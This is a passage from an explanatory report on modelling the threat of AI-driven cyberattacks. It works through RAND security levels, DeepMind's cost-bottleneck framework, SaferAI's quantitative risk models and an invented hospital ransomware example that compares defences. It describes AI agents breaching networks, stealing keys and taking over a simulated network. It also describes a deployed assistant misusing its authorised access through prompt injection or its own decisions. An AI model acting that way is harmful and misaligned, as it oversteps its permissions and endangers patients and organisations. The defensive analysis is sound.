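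The cases also weaken his argument that most organisations can expect to be left alone because attackers concentrate on valuable targets. One of Anthropic's victims had the wrong name, one installed the wrong package and one turned up in a scan of 9,000 addresses, but none was chosen for its value. A small firm with a weak password can't count on being ignored by an agent that tries everything within reach.

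Overall, this is good evidence that AI can find ways round encryption, as the cheap-bypass view claims, but weaker evidence that doing so is always cheap. The breaches in Anthropic's tests took one to four runs each, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get. A criminal might not be able to afford an attack on that scale, at least at 2026 prices.

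These incidents provide almost no evidence about whether the mathematics of encryption will remain secure, because the agents had easier ways in and all four cases ended before the autumn's cryptographic discoveries. A future codebreaking attack might look much like the Hugging Face intrusion to the victim, because an intruder who had calculated a signing key could make the same valid login tokens that the agents made with stolen keys.

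## How to model the threat and judge which defences matter

The intrusions of 2025 and 2026 show which weaknesses AI agents have exploited. An organisation deciding what to fix first also needs to know which weaknesses could lead to serious harm if exploited, and how much each defence would reduce the danger. Security teams work this out with a threat model, an explicit description of who might attack, from what starting point, by which routes and against which defences.

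### What goes into a threat model

A hospital's security team, for example, would start by listing its assets, the things worth protecting. Patient records have to stay private, and doctors have to be able to open them. Encryption helps only with privacy. An intruder who can't read an encrypted file can still delete it, or encrypt it again with a key the hospital doesn't have.

The size of an asset affects which defences work. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to stop people stealing a model's weights, or parameters. Weights can fill terabytes, so their owner has a reasonable chance of noticing or preventing a copy. The model's architecture is so much smaller that an engineer could memorise it. Hospital data also varies in size. If the hospital limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte archive of scans would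 take 23 days, but copying one politician's file might take a second.

The team then describes the attacker's resources. A human gang is usually short of skilled people, while an autonomous AI needs money for computing, a capable model without effective safeguards, and enough time before somebody cuts it off. Liu and colleagues, who ran the PACEbench tests, distinguish AI that helps a human attacker from AI that carries out the whole attack. This matters to a hospital because a person can walk in and plug in a device, but an AI would have to pay or deceive somebody to do it.

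Finally, the team chooses a starting point, traces the routes from there to each asset and notes the defences along each one.

### Outside, inside and already authorised

An AI outside the network has no login and can reach only what the hospital exposes to the internet. Encryption helps most in this case because it protects the traffic between the hospital and its laboratories, so the AI has to find another way in.

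An AI with a foothold might control a receptionist's computer, for example. That computer decrypts appointments and letters for the receptionist, so the AI can read them too. Encryption still protects a database whose key is stored elsewhere, and traffic between other machines. But the AI can now search for credentials, and each one it finds may make another system decrypt data for it.

A deployed AI assistant already has authorised access to some data. If a hospital lets the assistant summarise patient records, the hospital's systems have to decrypt the records for it, so encryption gives no protection if prompt injection or the assistant's own decisions lead it to misuse that access. The hospital has to rely on limiting what the assistant can read, change and send, because encryption helps only with data whose keys the assistant can't use.

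Test results apply mainly to the starting point that was tested. In AISI's Zero Energy and cloud tests, the models started with some access, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how likely an AI is to get in from the internet.

### Which costly stages does AI make cheap?

Google DeepMind's framework is a way to decide which parts of an attack deserve the most attention. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to require a lot of time, money or skill. Their method has four stages:

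1. Collect representative attacks. The team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-days. They compare the collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation.
2. Find the expensive parts of each attack, which they call bottlenecks.
3. Test how well an AI performs the skills those parts require.
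4. Estimate how much cheaper the AI would make each attack.

To check the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and money needed to repeat 13 major attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. Any phase that took at least 10 percent of the resources counted as a bottleneck. Weaponisation (preparing the malicious tools) was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took 36 percent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19 percent.

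These shares limit how much an attacker can save when AI improves at a single task. If AI cut the cost of weaponisation by 90 percent, an average attack would become only 32 percent cheaper. The same cut to reconnaissance would save about 50 percent. Making the installation phase free would save only 3 percent.

The survey was small, and one case could change an average greatly. The experts put the average cost of the final phase, in which the attacker carries out the goal of the attack, at $525,000, but excluding SolarWinds lowers that average to $16,500. The percentages are therefore more useful than the dollar figures.

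The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It passed 40 percent of the tests of staying hidden but only about 6 percent of the tests of exploiting flaws. These scores are far out of date, because AI has since improved most clearly at building exploits. But a security team can still use the list of bottlenecks and repeat the tests with each new model.

### Security levels matched to attackers

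RAND's researchers first sorted hacking operations into five classes by what the attacker can do, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They then listed ways to steal model weights, generally including a method only if they found evidence that it had worked in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to become practical. The list has 38 methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company.

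The researchers estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They drew on interviews with 32 people from government, the security industry, AI companies and related fields. They showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections, held workshops and took a rough average. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but the drafts may have influenced the answers, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

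The result was five security levels for AI developers. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines level 5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Level 5 covers buildings, staff and suppliers as well as computers, and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, acknowledges that this security conflicts with productivity.

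An organisation has to choose which attacker to plan for, because the levels don't specify one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the same approach to research ideas, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". The framework describes what protection against a chosen class of attacker would probably require. A hospital can use this reasoning without trying to reach level 5, which would cost far more than it could afford.

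An autonomous AI doesn't fit neatly into one of RAND's classes. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network in about 15 hours, which suggests the technical skill of a very good team, but it can't tap a cable or get a job as a hospital porter. A security team should rate the AI separately on each method of attack, as RAND does for human attackers with its feasibility scores.

### How SaferAI turns an attack into numbers

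The research organisation SaferAI tries to estimate the damage itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The team calculates an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps and multiplying the chances of each step succeeding, given that the previous one did. The team first estimates all the inputs for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents, police and industry data, and an expert's review. It then asks how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking exercises of a given difficulty.

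Nobody has measured that relationship, so the team relied on judgement. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the inputs for ransomware attacks on small companies. That model had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert could be asked for up to 50 estimates. For each one, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their differences in a workshop and then estimated everything again.

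For the other eight attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. When the team compared the simulated experts with the real ones on the ransomware model, their probability estimates differed by only 6 percent on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the total increase in risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times the simulated one.

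A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and calculates the damage each time. This produces a range of possible damage instead of one figure.

In the models, the AI of late 2025 appeared to increase the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduce it in the other two, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to simulated experts who thought AI would hinder attackers, and partly to those experts giving narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages. The two decreases are therefore hard to believe. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Its models also leave out new defences that organisations might adopt in response to AI.

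### A fictional hospital

The same multiplication works for a single hospital. Suppose an AI outside the network wants to lock the hospital out of its patient records and demand money to restore access. The numbers below are invented, and each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

1. The AI gains a foothold: 0.8.
2. It obtains credentials with wide access: 0.6.
3. It reaches the servers that hold the records: 0.5.
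4. It encrypts the records and deletes the backups connected to the network: 0.7.

The chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about one in six. If the AI attacks 20 similar hospitals and the results are independent, the chance that every attack fails is 0.832^20, or about 0.03, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 percent.

Now suppose the hospitals divide their networks so that an office computer normally can't connect to the record servers, which cuts the third chance from 0.5 to 0.1. The chance of success at any one hospital falls by four fifths, to 0.034. But an attacker who doesn't care which hospital pays still has about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at one or more of the 20.

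The AI's starting point changes these results considerably. An AI that begins with a foothold skips the first step, so its chance of success without segmentation is 0.21. An assistant with administrator rights on the record servers skips the first three steps, so if it misbehaves or somebody takes control of it, the chance of success is 0.7. Segmentation between the offices and those servers does not lower this chance, because the assistant is already on the protected side.

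### When the chances aren't independent

The 97 percent figure is correct only if the attacks on the 20 hospitals succeed or fail independently. But hospitals often buy the same remote-access equipment or use the same supplier. If the first step depends on a single flaw in equipment they all own, the AI gets a foothold either in every hospital, with a probability of 0.8, or in none. The chance of at least one success then falls to about 79 percent, provided the later steps remain independent.

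In the extreme case, the whole attack works at all 20 hospitals or at none. The chance of at least one success is then only 16.8 percent, but that is also the chance that all 20 lose their records. If the attacks were independent, the chance of all 20 losing their records would be less than one in a trillion. The average number of successful attacks is 3.4 in both cases. The shared flaw is much worse for a region's ambulance service, because there may be no working hospital to send patients to.

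The first hospital attacked can also warn the others, so they can disconnect the equipment before the AI reaches them. They have little time to do this if the AI attacks all 20 within an hour.

The steps of a single attack may also be related. Suppose the hospital thinks it is equally likely to face a strong AI, with a 90 percent chance of success at each of four steps, or a weak one, with a 40 percent chance. The strong AI would complete all four steps 66 percent of the time and the weak one 3 percent, so the attack's overall chance of success is about 34 percent. Treating the steps as independent, each with the average chance of 65 percent, would give only 18 percent.

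*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says the assumption of independent inputs is "rarely justified", because an AI that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. But estimating every relationship is hard, since five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. Murray and colleagues partly account for these relationships by linking the inputs to the AI's test scores and by taking all the values in each simulation from the same expert. If an expert thinks AI is strong at everything, the simulation keeps those high estimates together.

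### Comparing the controls

Using the example to compare the hospital's possible improvements requires two more invented details. First, the foothold chance of 0.8 combines two routes: a software flaw with a 0.6 chance of working and a stolen password with a 0.5 chance. If the two are independent and either is enough, the combined chance is 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8. Second, a successful attack closes the record system for 21 days, or for four days if the hospital has offline backups.

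To model alerting, suppose the security team removes half of the remaining intruders every four hours. The table uses the original assumption that the hospitals are independent.

| Added control | What changes | Chance of success per hospital | At least one success in 20 | Average outage per attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 0.168 | 97% | 3.5 days |
| Login keys held in hardware | Step 1 falls to 0.6 | 0.126 | 93% | 2.6 days |
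| Two-person approval | Step 4 falls to 0.4 | 0.096 | 87% | 2.0 days |
| Least privilege | Step 2 falls to 0.3 | 0.084 | 83% | 1.8 days |
| Segmentation | Step 3 falls to 0.1 | 0.034 | 50% | 0.7 days |
| Offline backups | Outage falls to 4 days | 0.168 | 97% | 0.7 days |
| Alerting, attack takes 15 hours | Team stops 93% | 0.012 | 22% | 0.3 days |
| Alerting, attack takes one hour | Team stops 16% | 0.141 | 95% | 3.0 days |

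Segmentation blocks a route however quickly the AI works, as long as no forgotten connection or permitted computer gives it a way round.

In this example, offline backups reduce the average outage as much as segmentation does, though they don't make a break-in less likely. An AI can't erase a disconnected disk. However, it can damage the records for weeks before anyone notices, so the hospital needs older copies and has to practise restoring them. Backups also don't stop the attacker from threatening to publish stolen records.

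Keys held in hardware block the stolen-password route. The improvement in the table is small because they leave the software flaw open.

Least privilege blocks a route only if it removes every chain of permissions leading to the records. Otherwise it just slows the intruder, and an AI might find a remaining chain in minutes where a person would need days.

Two-person approval prevents an administrator from deleting backups or changing the login system without a colleague's agreement. To get past it, the AI has to steal a second account, deceive the colleague or find a way to act without approval. Approval also makes the AI wait for a person, which gives the security team more time. In the example, lengthening an attack from one hour to 15 raises the share of attacks that alerting stops from 16 to 93 percent. Delay can therefore be very valuable in a hospital with a good security team, even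 if it would achieve little by itself.

Alerting loses the most value against a fast attacker. If the team took 14 days to remove half of all intruders, in line with the median detection time in Mandiant's investigations, it would stop about 3 percent of 15-hour attacks. The hospital can compensate by letting software isolate a suspicious computer automatically, but a false alarm might then disconnect a machine that a patient needs. Monthly patching also loses value now that exploits can appear within days or hours.

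Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging defences by how much they raise an attacker's costs, but higher costs alone may not be enough against a cheap AI. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy was $168 per attempt. With a success rate of 16.8%, an attacker would spend about $1,000 per successful attack. Segmentation would raise this to $5,000, still little compared with the ransom a hospital might pay. A hospital should therefore prefer controls that completely close a route of attack, and treat added cost to the attacker as a bonus.

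### Do these numbers give false precision?

The result of 0.168 looks more exact than it is, because nobody can know that the second step in the hospital example has a chance of exactly 0.6. If each of the four estimates could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the true answer could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.30. It would be more honest to tell the hospital's managers that the chance is roughly between one in 12 and one in three. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards also accept descriptions in words and rough scales, which may be better when there is little data.

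More detailed models wouldn't necessarily help. At a workshop Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, some doubted that complicated models were worthwhile with so little evidence, because the extra detail could make guesses look accurate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the risk of hacking is easier to estimate than the risk of biological attacks, because experts can use decades of breach reports and records of software flaws. But those records mostly describe human attackers.

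Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can disagree about the total damage and still agree on which defence helps most, and that this agreement may be enough to make a decision. Some of these researchers work at SaferAI, so they have an interest in defending such models, but the hospital example supports their point. Because the chances of the four steps are multiplied together, cutting the third from 0.5 to 0.1 divides the risk by five, while halving the second divides it by two. Segmentation therefore reduces the risk more than least privilege does, even if the estimates for getting a foothold and deleting backups are badly wrong.

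Missing a route is a more serious problem. Suppose a supplier's maintenance account gives the AI a separate 0.1 chance of reaching the records and shutting them down, and segmentation doesn't cover that account. Segmentation then lowers the total risk from 0.25 to 0.13, a cut of about half rather than four fifths. An AI that finds one route blocked will probably look for another, and it may find one that isn't on a fixed list. The hospital should keep adding routes as it discovers them, and treat the total as a minimum when it knows the list is incomplete.

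The comparison also depends on segmentation working as well as the hospital assumes. If it cuts the third step's chance of success only to 0.25, it helps no more than least privilege does. The hospital can check this by hiring testers to try to reach the record servers from an office computer. If 11 independent attempts all failed, the hospital could be 95 percent confident that attackers of similar skill had a chance below 0.25.
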